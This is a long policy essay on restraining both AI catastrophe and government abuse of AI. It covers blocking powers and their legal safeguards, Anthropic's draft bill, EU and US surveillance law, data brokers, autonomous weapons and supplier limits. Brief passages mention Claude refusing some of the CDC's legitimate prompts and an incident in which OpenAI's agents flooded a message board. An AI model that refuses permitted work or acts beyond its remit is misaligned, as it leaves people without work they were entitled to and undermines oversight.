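A small model can show when a middle course makes sense. Its numbers are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Let *s* be the strength of government control over AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (total). Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 4(1 − *s*)² percent, and the risk that the government abuses its control to impose a tyranny is 4*s*² percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the sum to minimise is:

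total risk = 4(1 − *s*)² + 4*s*²

The total risk is 4% both with no control, when it all comes from catastrophe, and with total control, when it all comes from abuse. Adding control lowers the total until the next small step creates as much risk as it removes. That happens when 8(1 − *s*) = 8*s*, or *s* = 0.5, where each risk is 1% and the total is 2%.

Now suppose that safeguards halve the risk of abuse at every level of control, to 2*s*². The best level of control rises to 2/3 and the total risk falls to 1.33%. Most of this benefit comes directly from the safeguards, since the total would still fall to 1.5% if control stayed at 0.5. The rest comes from the stronger control that the safeguards make worthwhile. People who want strict control of AI therefore have a reason to support limits on whoever exercises it.

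| Control (*s*) | Total risk | Total if safeguards halve abuse | Total with square roots instead of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 2.5% | 2.38% | 5.46% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.5% | 5.66% |
| 0.67 | 2.22% | 1.33% | 5.58% |
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 4% |

The middle course has the lowest total risk here only because of the shape of the curves. With squares, raising control from 0 to 0.25 removes 1.75 percentage points of catastrophe risk and adds 0.25 points of abuse risk. If the risks are 4√(1 − *s*) and 4√*s*, the same step removes about 0.5 points and adds 2. The middle then has the highest total risk, and the two extremes tie for the lowest. Safeguards that halved the abuse risk would break the tie by lowering the total risk under total control to 2%.

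Both square-root curves match real worries. The curve for catastrophe fits the easy bomb, because stopping most attackers achieves little when one is enough to cause a catastrophe. Much of the danger of turnkey totalitarianism arrives as soon as the machinery exists, which fits the curve for abuse.

A power to halt a few companies' training runs is probably closer to the squares, because those companies account for much of the danger and an order to stop training doesn't help anyone watch citizens. But nobody has measured either curve, and the catastrophe curve could change shape as open-weight models catch up. The best level also depends on values. Someone who thinks tyranny is twice as bad as the catastrophe should give the abuse risk double weight, which lowers the best *s* to 1/3.

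### Safeguards and the Constitution

Narrow legal grounds make a blocking power harder to abuse. If a law lets officials block models that are "harmful to society", they can decide that criticism of the government is harmful. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to prevent acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. A legislature could apply the same test, which would let officials block a model that helps people build biological weapons but not one that expresses unpopular opinions. However, officials could not act on a danger that the legislature had failed to foresee.

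The burden of proof determines who wins when the evidence is unclear. If a company has to prove that its model is safe, officials can delay it indefinitely by asking for more tests. But most models of doubtful safety will go ahead if the government has to prove they are dangerous. Consider a model with a 10% chance of killing 10,000 people. A government that had to show that the disaster was more likely than not could not block it, even though it would kill 1,000 people on average. A better law would make the government prove that the risk exceeded a stated level.

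Deadlines prevent officials from blocking a model by never deciding. The law also has to specify what happens when officials miss one. If the model stays blocked, the deadline has no effect, but if the model can be released by default, an understaffed agency will let through models that nobody has examined.

Courts would check whether a blocking order complies with the Constitution as well as the statute. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect US judges to treat licences for models very differently from secrecy rules for research. Mark and Scher favour both policies, and Scher works at the same institute as Barnett.

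They think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its trained parameters. Even if it covered a model, they expect courts to accept a licensing system with proper procedures. A rule that classified AI research as secret would be harder to defend, because courts presume that such bans on publication are unconstitutional unless the government shows a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. An American court could therefore strike down the limits on research that Barnett expects to need but uphold a limit on training runs.

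The law has not settled whether software is speech. In the 1990s, the US government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court agreed with him that software could be speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a system that required cinemas to get a censor's approval before showing a film. It held that the censor had to bear the burden of proof, approve the film or go to court within a short fixed time, and allow a prompt ruling by a judge. If courts came to treat the release of a model as speech, a government licensing system for AI would probably need similar safeguards.

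Mark and Scher see administrative law as the larger obstacle to licensing. Under the "major questions doctrine", an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. Even with that permission, its usual procedures may be too slow for AI. Because fair procedures take time, several proposals let officials act quickly but only for a short period.

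Independent evaluators make it harder for an agency to invent a danger as a pretext for blocking a model. If several of them find no danger and the agency blocks the model anyway, a judge will expect an explanation. But a government that licenses evaluators can also refuse licences to those whose findings it dislikes, so courts need to review the licensing rules too.

Expiry dates force officials to justify an order again to extend it, and a legislature can also attach one to the whole law. But the model may still be as dangerous when the order runs out. Renewal can also become routine. For more than four decades, US presidents have kept renewing the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

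None of these safeguards would stop the private hint to the company with $4 billion at stake. A law could require officials to put every request to a developer in writing and publish it after a fixed period. Some officials would still make requests by phone, but they would be breaking the law, and a company employee could report them.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

Some of these safeguards appear in an extreme form in a draft federal bill that Anthropic showed to congressional offices and Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could stop a model only over an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A judge in Washington would decide, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce act first.

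Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a court, separate from any evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would rule "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from not issuing an order.

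Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim does prefer some parts of the draft to the FRONTIER Act, including the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

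Going to court could be too slow for an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents filled their message board in less than a week. Federal judges can act within a day in an emergency, but the department would first have to build a detailed case, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

Anthropic has reason to fear arbitrary officials. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court when it called in June for governments to have blocking power. Hashim reads the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it.

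Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the company's draft AI safety bill turned the June proposal into legislative language and left out some things the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino still does not acknowledge the draft's central problem. Mowshowitz considers it a very bad sign that Anthropic offered such a bill as a starting point as late as September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the draft after advocates protested. Cimino has conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

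Fear of government abuse can explain the court hearing and the high burden of proof, but not the weak rules for evaluators, because good independent evidence restrains officials as well as developers. Those rules mainly benefit the company. The draft as a whole gives up speed and any federal power to act on a danger that is serious but not yet imminent.

### Chips that need regular signatures

In his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a protection against abuse that does not rely on judges. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received new digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of which had no ties to a military. Consumer chips would be exempt.

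Buterin wanted the option of cutting the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. Under his proposal, chips would need signatures from three bodies to keep running. The same signatures would work on every chip, so if any of the bodies refused to sign, all the chips would stop. Officials therefore could not punish a critic or favour a friend by stopping one company's chips and leaving another's running, and a government that pushed for a shutdown would lose its own AI too.

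Under his proposal, the signers could stop one dangerous model only by also stopping the AI that hospitals and banks use, so they would refuse to act in all but the worst emergencies. For example, nobody would have shut down the world's datacenters over the break-in at Hugging Face.

The three bodies would also need to be very reliable, since each could threaten to stop the world's AI unless it got its way. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 1% chance per year of withholding its signature for a bad reason. The chance of a needless shutdown is then about 3% a year. If any two signatures were enough, that chance would fall to about 0.03%, but two bodies would have to withhold their signatures to stop a real disaster.

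Chips already in use lack the necessary component, and a country that makes its own chips could leave it out. Cheaper training would also weaken the scheme, because people could eventually train dangerous models on the exempt consumer chips. The location-tracking chips that Barnett recommends identify individual machines, which would make them more useful against smugglers but also easier to use against a dissident.

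A country could adopt both a court procedure and Buterin's chips, since the procedure targets a single model and the chips target a worldwide emergency. Neither would cover a model that is gradually becoming dangerous, which Amodei's capability thresholds are meant to address.

### When the government is the developer

These proposals assume that the government and the developer are separate. A government could instead take over frontier development and run it as a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make such a US project safer, without saying whether the project would be a good idea.

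Her main proposed check is a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval for major decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. Before each stage, the project would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The people measuring the risks would be separate from those managing them.

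Hastings-Woodhouse also wants employees to be able to object formally and anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve their complaints. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system US intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

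These features are better suited to preventing accidents than abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a response plan for "internal power grabs", but experts in AI risk are better qualified to judge whether a model might escape than whether a president plans to use it against opponents. If the president could dismiss these experts, they would also risk their jobs whenever they refused. A single government project might leave no private developer able to turn the president down, so Congress would have to limit both how the government built the model and how it used it.

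## Legal limits on governments' own use of AI

The European Union explicitly bans certain government uses of AI. The United States relies mostly on rules that agencies write for themselves and on constitutional limits on searches, which judges developed in cases about bank records and landline telephones. Both leave intelligence services and armed forces much freer than police.

### What the EU bans

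Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices for everyone, including public authorities. The European Commission first proposed four bans, on some kinds of manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring and live biometric identification, and the final version had eight. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits data-protection bodies and campaign groups with an important part in defending basic rights as the law took shape. Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

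Five of the bans matter most for state misuse, and each leaves something legal:

| Banned | Still legal |
|---|---|
| Scoring people on their behaviour or character and then treating them unfairly because of it | Assessing people for a specific lawful purpose, such as checking a benefit claim |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Predictions that support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
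| Building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or camera footage | Databases of police or passport photographs |
| Using faces or other body data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling biometric data that police collected lawfully |
| Live identification of people in public places by police | The same, for three purposes and with permission |

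The three purposes are finding missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a copy of the legal text, limits the third to listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police need approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start first and request approval within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the request is rejected.

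Suppose a European interior minister wants to know who attended a protest against the government. Police could not lawfully run live facial recognition on the crowd, because identifying protesters fits none of the three purposes. But the ban covers only live systems, so they could film the march and identify the faces the next day. The Act restricts these later searches by classing the software as high-risk, requiring police to seek approval within 48 hours, and forbidding searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. However, the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, and the ones for police software now start in December 2027. Until then, the protesters have to rely on national law and Europe's data-protection rules.

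The minister's other option is the domestic intelligence service. The AI Act does not apply to systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. If the police also use the system to investigate ordinary crimes, the Act applies to that use. But the government is the first to decide what counts as national security, and a minister who wants the names can call the organisers a threat.

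Judges can overrule governments. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had to approve it. Campaigners had brought the case nearly eight years earlier.

The Act's penalties are also weaker against governments. A company that uses a banned system can face a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether, and how much, its own public authorities can be fined. Some police forces are also exempt from some of the bans. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the bans on certain police uses rest on the EU's data-protection powers. Denmark has a treaty opt-out from those powers, and Ireland has a partial one.

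### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. A country that ratifies it promises that its public authorities will use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also assess the risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether to ban some uses.

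The treaty is broader than Article 5 but much less specific, so it would not settle whether the minister may film the march. It excludes national defence entirely. Countries also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international human-rights law. The treaty has no court of its own. Instead, the member governments meet to review one another's reports, and they want the same exemptions as the governments they are checking.

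### China's rules for companies

A state can regulate AI companies strictly without restraining itself. Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, uses China as an example in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*. He thinks AI rules protect human rights only where a government can enforce them, has power over the technology, and is committed to rights even when they constrain it. He credits China with only the first two.

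China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 resembles Europe's data-protection law on paper. Risse distinguishes its horizontal rules, between citizens and companies, from the vertical relationship between citizens and the state. A delivery company in Shanghai needs a legal basis, often consent, to use a customer's address. When the police want that address, "national security" and "social stability" override the law. In practice, those terms mean whatever the Communist Party needs, and no independent body can refuse the police access to the company's records.

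In Risse's view, regional differences do little to change this. Chinese cities run their own AI experiments, and the social credit system consists of local schemes and blacklists rather than one national score. But the central government authorises the experiments and can end them. Hong Kong had independent courts and a free press until they conflicted with Beijing's wishes, and Beijing imposed its National Security Law there in 2020.

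The two systems differ in that a European can take the government to a court it does not control, and a newspaper can report on the case. The wording of the law does not separate them, since Europe's AI Act also has a national-security exemption. That exemption becomes more dangerous where governments have weakened their courts.

The United States has nearly the opposite arrangement. Its constitution restrains the state, but no comprehensive federal privacy law restrains companies. Risse counts more than 140 countries with national data-protection laws. American companies can therefore collect and sell large amounts of personal information, and the government buys some of it.

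### The third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge grants only if they show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect to find it. But they do not need a warrant for actions that do not count as searches.

The US Supreme Court has held that getting someone's records from a company often does not count as a search under the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it ruled that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had shown them to the bank and taken the risk that it would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, to the telephone numbers a person dials. The doctrine did limited damage to privacy when companies held little about their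 customers, but phone companies, app makers and email providers now hold records of most of what people do.

The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained Timothy Carpenter's phone location records from his network without a warrant. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search, because the records amounted to a detailed log of where he had been and he could hardly avoid creating them. It did not decide whether getting records for a shorter period would also be a search.

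They did so on 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police had asked Google which phones were nearby. Google's Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres, and could estimate which floor it was on. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter and that Okello Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on. The Court disagreed, six to three. It reasoned that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can reveal a great deal, and that police can pick the two most interesting hours from a complete record. It also concluded that users had not really chosen to share their location data, since Google kept prompting them and told Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" otherwise.

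Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, derive two questions from the decision. The first is whether the information is highly sensitive. The second is whether people shared it because they wanted the company to have it, or only because the service needed it. By this test, emails and photographs in online storage should be protected. Protection for internet searches is less certain. The lawyer William Fallon notes that, before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court had held that people generally cannot expect privacy in their unprotected Google searches.

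The interior minister's protest would also be a hard case in an American court. The Supreme Court distinguished *Chatrie* from an older decision that let police follow a car with a radio beeper, partly because the car had stayed on public roads. A government lawyer could likewise argue that a crowd scanned with facial recognition is on a public street. Laperruque and Ringrose think it makes no sense to protect people inside a church or a clinic but let the state record everyone who walks in. They are probably right, but no Supreme Court ruling settles the question.

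### From a weather app to a federal agency

Suppose Ana, who lives in Ohio, installs a free weather app and lets it use her location. The app links her location to her phone's advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognise the device without knowing her name. When the app has space for an advertisement, it auctions the space automatically and sends the ID and location to the bidders. Some of them keep the information even if they lose.

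A data broker gathers such records from many apps, sorts them by ID and sells them to a surveillance company. The company puts them into a search tool and sells licences to the government. An official draws a circle on a map around an immigration lawyer's office and sees Ana's phone among the dots. The phone is at one house at night and at one office during the day. Very few people share both addresses, and the official finds her name in property records.

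At no point in this chain does anyone have to ask a judge, although the same information would require a warrant if the official got it in other ways:

| What the official does | Is a warrant necessary? |
|---|---|
| Searches Ana's phone after arresting her | Yes, except in an emergency |
| Orders her phone company to hand over its location records | Yes, even for two hours |
| Orders the weather company to hand over her location history | Very probably, after *Chatrie* |
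| Buys the same history from a broker | Agencies say no, and the Supreme Court has not decided |
| Looks up who owns the house where the phone spends the night | No |
| Searches the purchased records again a year later, for another reason | No settled rule requires one |

Federal agencies have used this route for years. Biometric Update's *DHS quietly built pathway to track Americans through advertising data economy* reports that Customs and Border Protection tested whether advertising IDs could reconstruct people's movements across the country. Venkatesh and Yu (2026) report in *DHS is Circumventing Constitution by Buying Data* that the agency paid one broker more than $2 million in 2019 and 2020. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which sued to get the government's documents. One of the documents is a memo in which lawyers for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) appear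 to argue that *Carpenter* does not apply because the purchased records carry advertising IDs instead of names or phone numbers. This is a poor argument, since agencies buy the records to find out where particular people go. The Department of Homeland Security's own privacy officer asked how IDs would be linked to individuals.

The FBI also buys such data. Its director, Kash Patel, confirmed this to the Senate Intelligence Committee in March 2026, reversing what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Patel testified that the purchases were consistent with the Constitution and federal law on electronic communications, according to FedScoop (2026).

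He may be right about current law. *Surveillance for Sale*, in Criminal Legal News, points out that in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* the government had ordered companies to hand over records. A broker sells willingly, and courts have long let police use information that a private party volunteers. But Ana did not volunteer anything. If she keeps her right to privacy when the weather company holds records of her movements, it is odd that she should lose it because the government paid for them. Laperruque and Ringrose think *Chatrie* has laid the foundation for extending that right to purchased data, but they expect a court case to take years, and people rarely learn about a secret purchase that they could challenge.

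In June 2026, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) cancelled its contract for Webloc, a tool that searches location data from advertising systems. It did so without a court ruling, after questions from Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Representative Michael Cloud, a Republican. *Wyden, Cloud Secure Major Privacy Victory* (2026), a statement from Wyden's office, reports that the agency ran 341 searches, 222 of them tied to active case numbers. After an arson attack near a defence contractor's offices, investigators used the tool to look at phones in the area. The prosecutor and the judge were so uncomfortable with this that the ATF then got a court order for phone-tower records.

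Wyden has campaigned against these purchases for years, so his office had good reason to present the outcome as a victory. Still, the case shows that agencies can sometimes get a court order for similar evidence when they have a real crime to investigate. The outcome also depended heavily on luck, because Cloud had to ask the right question at a hearing. ICE bought the same tool, and in March 71 members of Congress were still asking for an investigation of its purchases.

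### Searching data the government already has

The Fourth Amendment mostly limits how the state acquires information, and places far fewer limits on how the state uses it afterwards. The lack of limits on use matters more now that AI can analyse everything an agency holds. Amodei points out that civil-liberties law was not written with this ability in mind.

The main American dispute over this concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without individual warrants. If an American emails a cousin in Mexico who is a target, the government gets that message too, and officials can later search the database for the American's name without a warrant.

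Courts disagree about those searches. As Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) explains, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that searching the database is a separate Fourth Amendment event from collecting the messages. A lower court held in 2025 that a search for an American needs a warrant. The special court that oversees foreign surveillance has taken a different view.

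Section 702 of FISA lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year approval that runs until March 2027. In November, US intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore the law. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), nobody had decided by 18 November whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, and privacy groups want a warrant rule first. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were pushing for renewal before the newly elected Congress meets.

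A warrant rule written for human analysts could miss the most important AI searches. An analyst who types in a person's name is clearly searching for that person. An AI model could instead read the whole database without being given a name and list everyone who seems to be planning a strike. If the law defined a search as looking up a particular person, it would not cover this analysis, even though the analysis exposes far more people. Legislators would have to cover any automated analysis that singles out an American.

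### Autonomous weapons

The Defense Department regulates its autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The 2023 version permits them but requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for most of these weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that approval in cases of urgent military need.

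Judgment can be "appropriate" without a person approving every shot. For example, a commander who sends a drone to destroy any tank in a certain valley may have exercised enough judgment by choosing the valley, the hour and the kind of target.

The directive is the department's own policy, so its leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress, and it does not bind the police or immigration officers. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law at home, but it has exceptions, including the Insurrection Act, under which the president can deploy troops against an uprising. The Posse Comitatus Act does not cover a police department's armed drones.

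In his June essay, Amodei proposes a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, for police as well as soldiers. The ban would disrupt little now, before anyone depends on such weapons, but legislators would have to define them carefully. For example, if one officer supervised 20 police drones and each proposed a target every ten seconds, the officer would formally approve every attack but have only half a second for each decision, so the drones would in effect choose the targets.

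A president willing to use drones on protesters might also be willing to break the ban. But the ban would still make the order plainly illegal, which gives officers, and perhaps the machines themselves, a clear reason to refuse.

Amodei suggests that judges or a legal review panel could control an off switch for weapons used abroad. A panel that reports to the defence secretary could do little to restrain him, and judges would have to learn of a misuse in time to stop it. The switch would also be an obvious target for enemy hackers.

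### Closing the data-broker gap

Amodei also wants to stop the government from buying Americans' data for bulk analysis. This is the most developed of his civil-liberties proposals because legislators had worked on it for years before he endorsed it. The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, but it did not become law.

The broadest current bill on both purchases and Section 702 is the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced on 12 March. It would ban the purchases and require a warrant to search the Section 702 database for Americans, with exceptions for emergencies. A companion bill, *H.R. 7901* (2026), went to House committees the same day. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act has returned as part of another House bill, the *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act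 of 2026*, which went to committee on 5 March.

Two other House bills would require warrants. The *Surveillance Accountability Act* (2026) would require one for every search that significantly affects someone's privacy, and would let people sue over violations. A bill that Congressman Keith Self introduced in July would require federal officers to get one before searching data from state and local cameras and number-plate readers. Like the FRONTIER Act, these bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

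Some states have moved faster. Montana has stopped its police from buying such data, and Wyden's office says Oregon, Maryland, Virginia and Connecticut ban the sale of the kind of location data the ATF bought. But a state law can do little about records that an out-of-state broker sells to a federal agency.

A federal ban would need to cover conclusions drawn from data as well as the data itself. Otherwise a contractor could keep Ana's records, analyse them with its own AI and sell the agency a list of people who visited the immigration lawyer, without the agency ever buying location data. Another Wyden bill would prevent advertising networks from harvesting and selling precise locations. It would also protect people from foreign governments and stalkers, but the advertising industry has much more to lose from it.

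### AI for people facing the government

Amodei proposes that anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI it uses against them. If the tax service audits someone with a frontier model, for example, that person could use an equally capable one to check the audit's reasoning and write a reply. He suggests basing this on administrative law, the right to due process or the Sixth Amendment's right to a lawyer.

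The Sixth Amendment would be the narrowest basis, because it applies only to criminal prosecutions and would not cover a tax audit, a deportation or a lost benefit. The cost of giving people the same computing the government uses should be manageable in most cases. If the government spends $40 on computing for an audit, matching that for the taxpayer would cost about $40 more, far less than a tax lawyer charges.

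But even if both sides had equal AI, the government would still have Ana's bank records, the data of everyone it compared her with, and the power to decide whom to audit. She could not use her model to show that officials had picked her for political reasons unless they had to disclose how they chose their cases. She would also need her conversations with it to stay private. Laperruque and Ringrose write that the techniques *Chatrie* leaves unsettled include searches of AI prompts, in which police ask a company who typed a certain question.

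The proposal would also give AI companies, including Amodei's, publicly funded customers. That doesn't make it a bad idea, but it is a reason to let people use any suitable model, including free open-weight ones.

### The security case for exemptions

Intelligence agencies have good reasons to want different rules from those for the police. A spy service that published its risk assessments would help its targets avoid it. It often acts on early hints that would not amount to probable cause, and people could die if it waits. Weapons that shoot down incoming missiles may have to fire before a human can decide. Officials also ask why the FBI should be forbidden to buy data that any advertiser can buy, especially since foreign governments could buy it too. Patel says the purchases have produced "valuable intelligence", and Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, has defended them.

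These reasons justify secrecy and speed more than they justify having no outside check. The US court for foreign surveillance has met in secret since the late 1970s. The EU's rules on live facial recognition and the American reform bill both let officials act in an emergency before getting approval. The advertiser, unlike the government, cannot arrest or deport Ana.

The evidence that agencies need warrantless searches for Americans is also weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the reform bill, cites a 2023 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. The board found that agencies had not shown these searches to be nearly as valuable as the Section 702 programme as a whole. The group says the board has since been "gutted" and can no longer issue such reports, so the public is unlikely to learn soon whether that finding still holds.

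The group argues that officials with adequate reason to think an American is involved in a threat could probably get a warrant. But that argument does not cover Americans in the database who are victims, such as an engineer whose computer Chinese hackers have broken into, because officials have no probable cause to suspect her. They could ask for her consent, but only once they know whom the hackers have attacked. A separate rule for searches to find victims would deal with this better than exempting every search from the warrant requirement. It could forbid officials to use what they find against the victim.

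The same approach would improve Europe's exemption. A government could exempt operations against foreign armies and spies, and require an independent judge's approval whenever an agency used AI on the country's own population. Some cases would still need secrecy, but the government could no longer avoid the AI Act by giving the work to a different agency.

### Learning one fact without the rest

Some conflicts between security and privacy become easier to resolve if an agency can get an answer without getting the data behind it. Researchers call this structured transparency. Suppose a judge has allowed the police to find out whether any of three suspects was near a burning building. A company has location records for 10,000 phones in the area. The police should not see the records for other people's phones, and they do not want the company to know whom they suspect.

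A method called private set intersection can do this. A public formula turns each phone's ID into a number *h*. The police choose a secret number *a* and the company chooses a secret number *b*. Then:

1. The police raise each suspect's *h* to the power *a* and send the results. The company raises them to the power *b* and sends them back.
2. The company raises the *h* of each phone in its records to the power *b*, shuffles the results and sends them. The police raise them to the power *a*.
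3. The police look for numbers that appear in both lists.

A phone in both lists gives the same number, because (*h*^*a*)^*b* = (*h*^*b*)^*a*. Both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime, which makes the powers very hard to undo if the prime is large enough. For example, with a tiny prime, 23, and *a* = 3 and *b* = 7, a suspect's phone with *h* = 5 becomes 10 and then 14 if *a* is applied first, and 17 and then 14 if *b* is applied first. A stranger's phone with *h* = 7 becomes 5 and then 10 if *b* is applied first, so it does not match. The police learn which suspects were there and how many phones there were, but nothing useful about anyone else.

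The mathematics does not ensure that the question is fair. If the police submitted the IDs of everyone in the city, they would learn who had been near the building. The company can count the entries and reject a list longer than the judge allowed, but it cannot see whose IDs are on the list, so the judge would also have to sign the approved IDs in a form the company could check. Permitted answers can also reveal more when combined. If an agency learns that 41 people attended a union meeting, and then that 40 of them live outside Elm Street, it can work out that exactly one attendee lives on Elm Street.

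This method also requires suspects, and the police in *Chatrie* had none. Google and the police used a cruder form of structured transparency instead. Google first gave the police anonymous records for 19 users near the credit union. The police narrowed these to nine, received two hours of movements for each, and then asked for three names. Google didn't name the other 16, but the second set of records showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital, from which an officer could have guessed some of the names.

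AI could answer more complicated questions in a similar way. A model might read a million messages and show officials only the ones that describe a bomb plot. That would be less intrusive than letting people read them all, but within a minute somebody could change the instruction to look for labor strikes instead, and the people whose messages it read would not notice. An outside inspector would have to control the instruction and record every change.

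The data also remains available for someone to buy, steal or demand later. Google removed that danger for its Location History in July 2025, when it began storing the records on users' phones. Google now says it cannot answer the kind of warrant that led the police to Chatrie. The change protects Ana's visit to the lawyer, but it would also protect robbers from such warrants.

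## Company limits on military and surveillance use

A company that sells AI to a government can set limits on its use even where the law does not. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and in February 2026 the Trump administration declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since ruled on that label, one in favor of Anthropic and one in favor of the administration.

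### What a supplier can control

A supplier can train its model to refuse certain requests, run software that monitors for misuse, and forbid some uses by contract. Commercial customers of Claude are subject to all three, and Anthropic can close their accounts.

Much of this stops working on a classified network, where the government or a contractor runs the model out of the supplier's sight. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites evidence, which the Pentagon did not dispute, that Anthropic could not read the military's prompts there, change a model after delivery or switch it off. The government version of Claude included software that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything.

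The remaining limits were training and the contract. Training works without a connection, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But a model can only use the information it receives. If someone asks it to match 500 names with 500 addresses, it may not be able to tell whether the list belongs to a flood-relief office or an agency watching protesters.

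A contract can forbid the second use outright, but the company can enforce the ban only if it learns of a violation. A soldier who told Anthropic what a classified system was doing would probably be committing a crime. If the company sued, the government could ask the judge to exclude the evidence as a state secret. The company's most practical sanction is to withhold the next version of its model, and the Pentagon later treated its own dependence on new versions as a danger.

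The contract still has some value. Military lawyers read contracts before they approve a new use, and a written ban gives an honest officer a reason to object.

### Sales through Palantir

Anthropic also supplied Claude to classified networks indirectly, through partners such as Palantir, a data-analysis company. Those partners agreed to the usage policy, so if a military unit broke it, Anthropic's first complaint would be against the partner.

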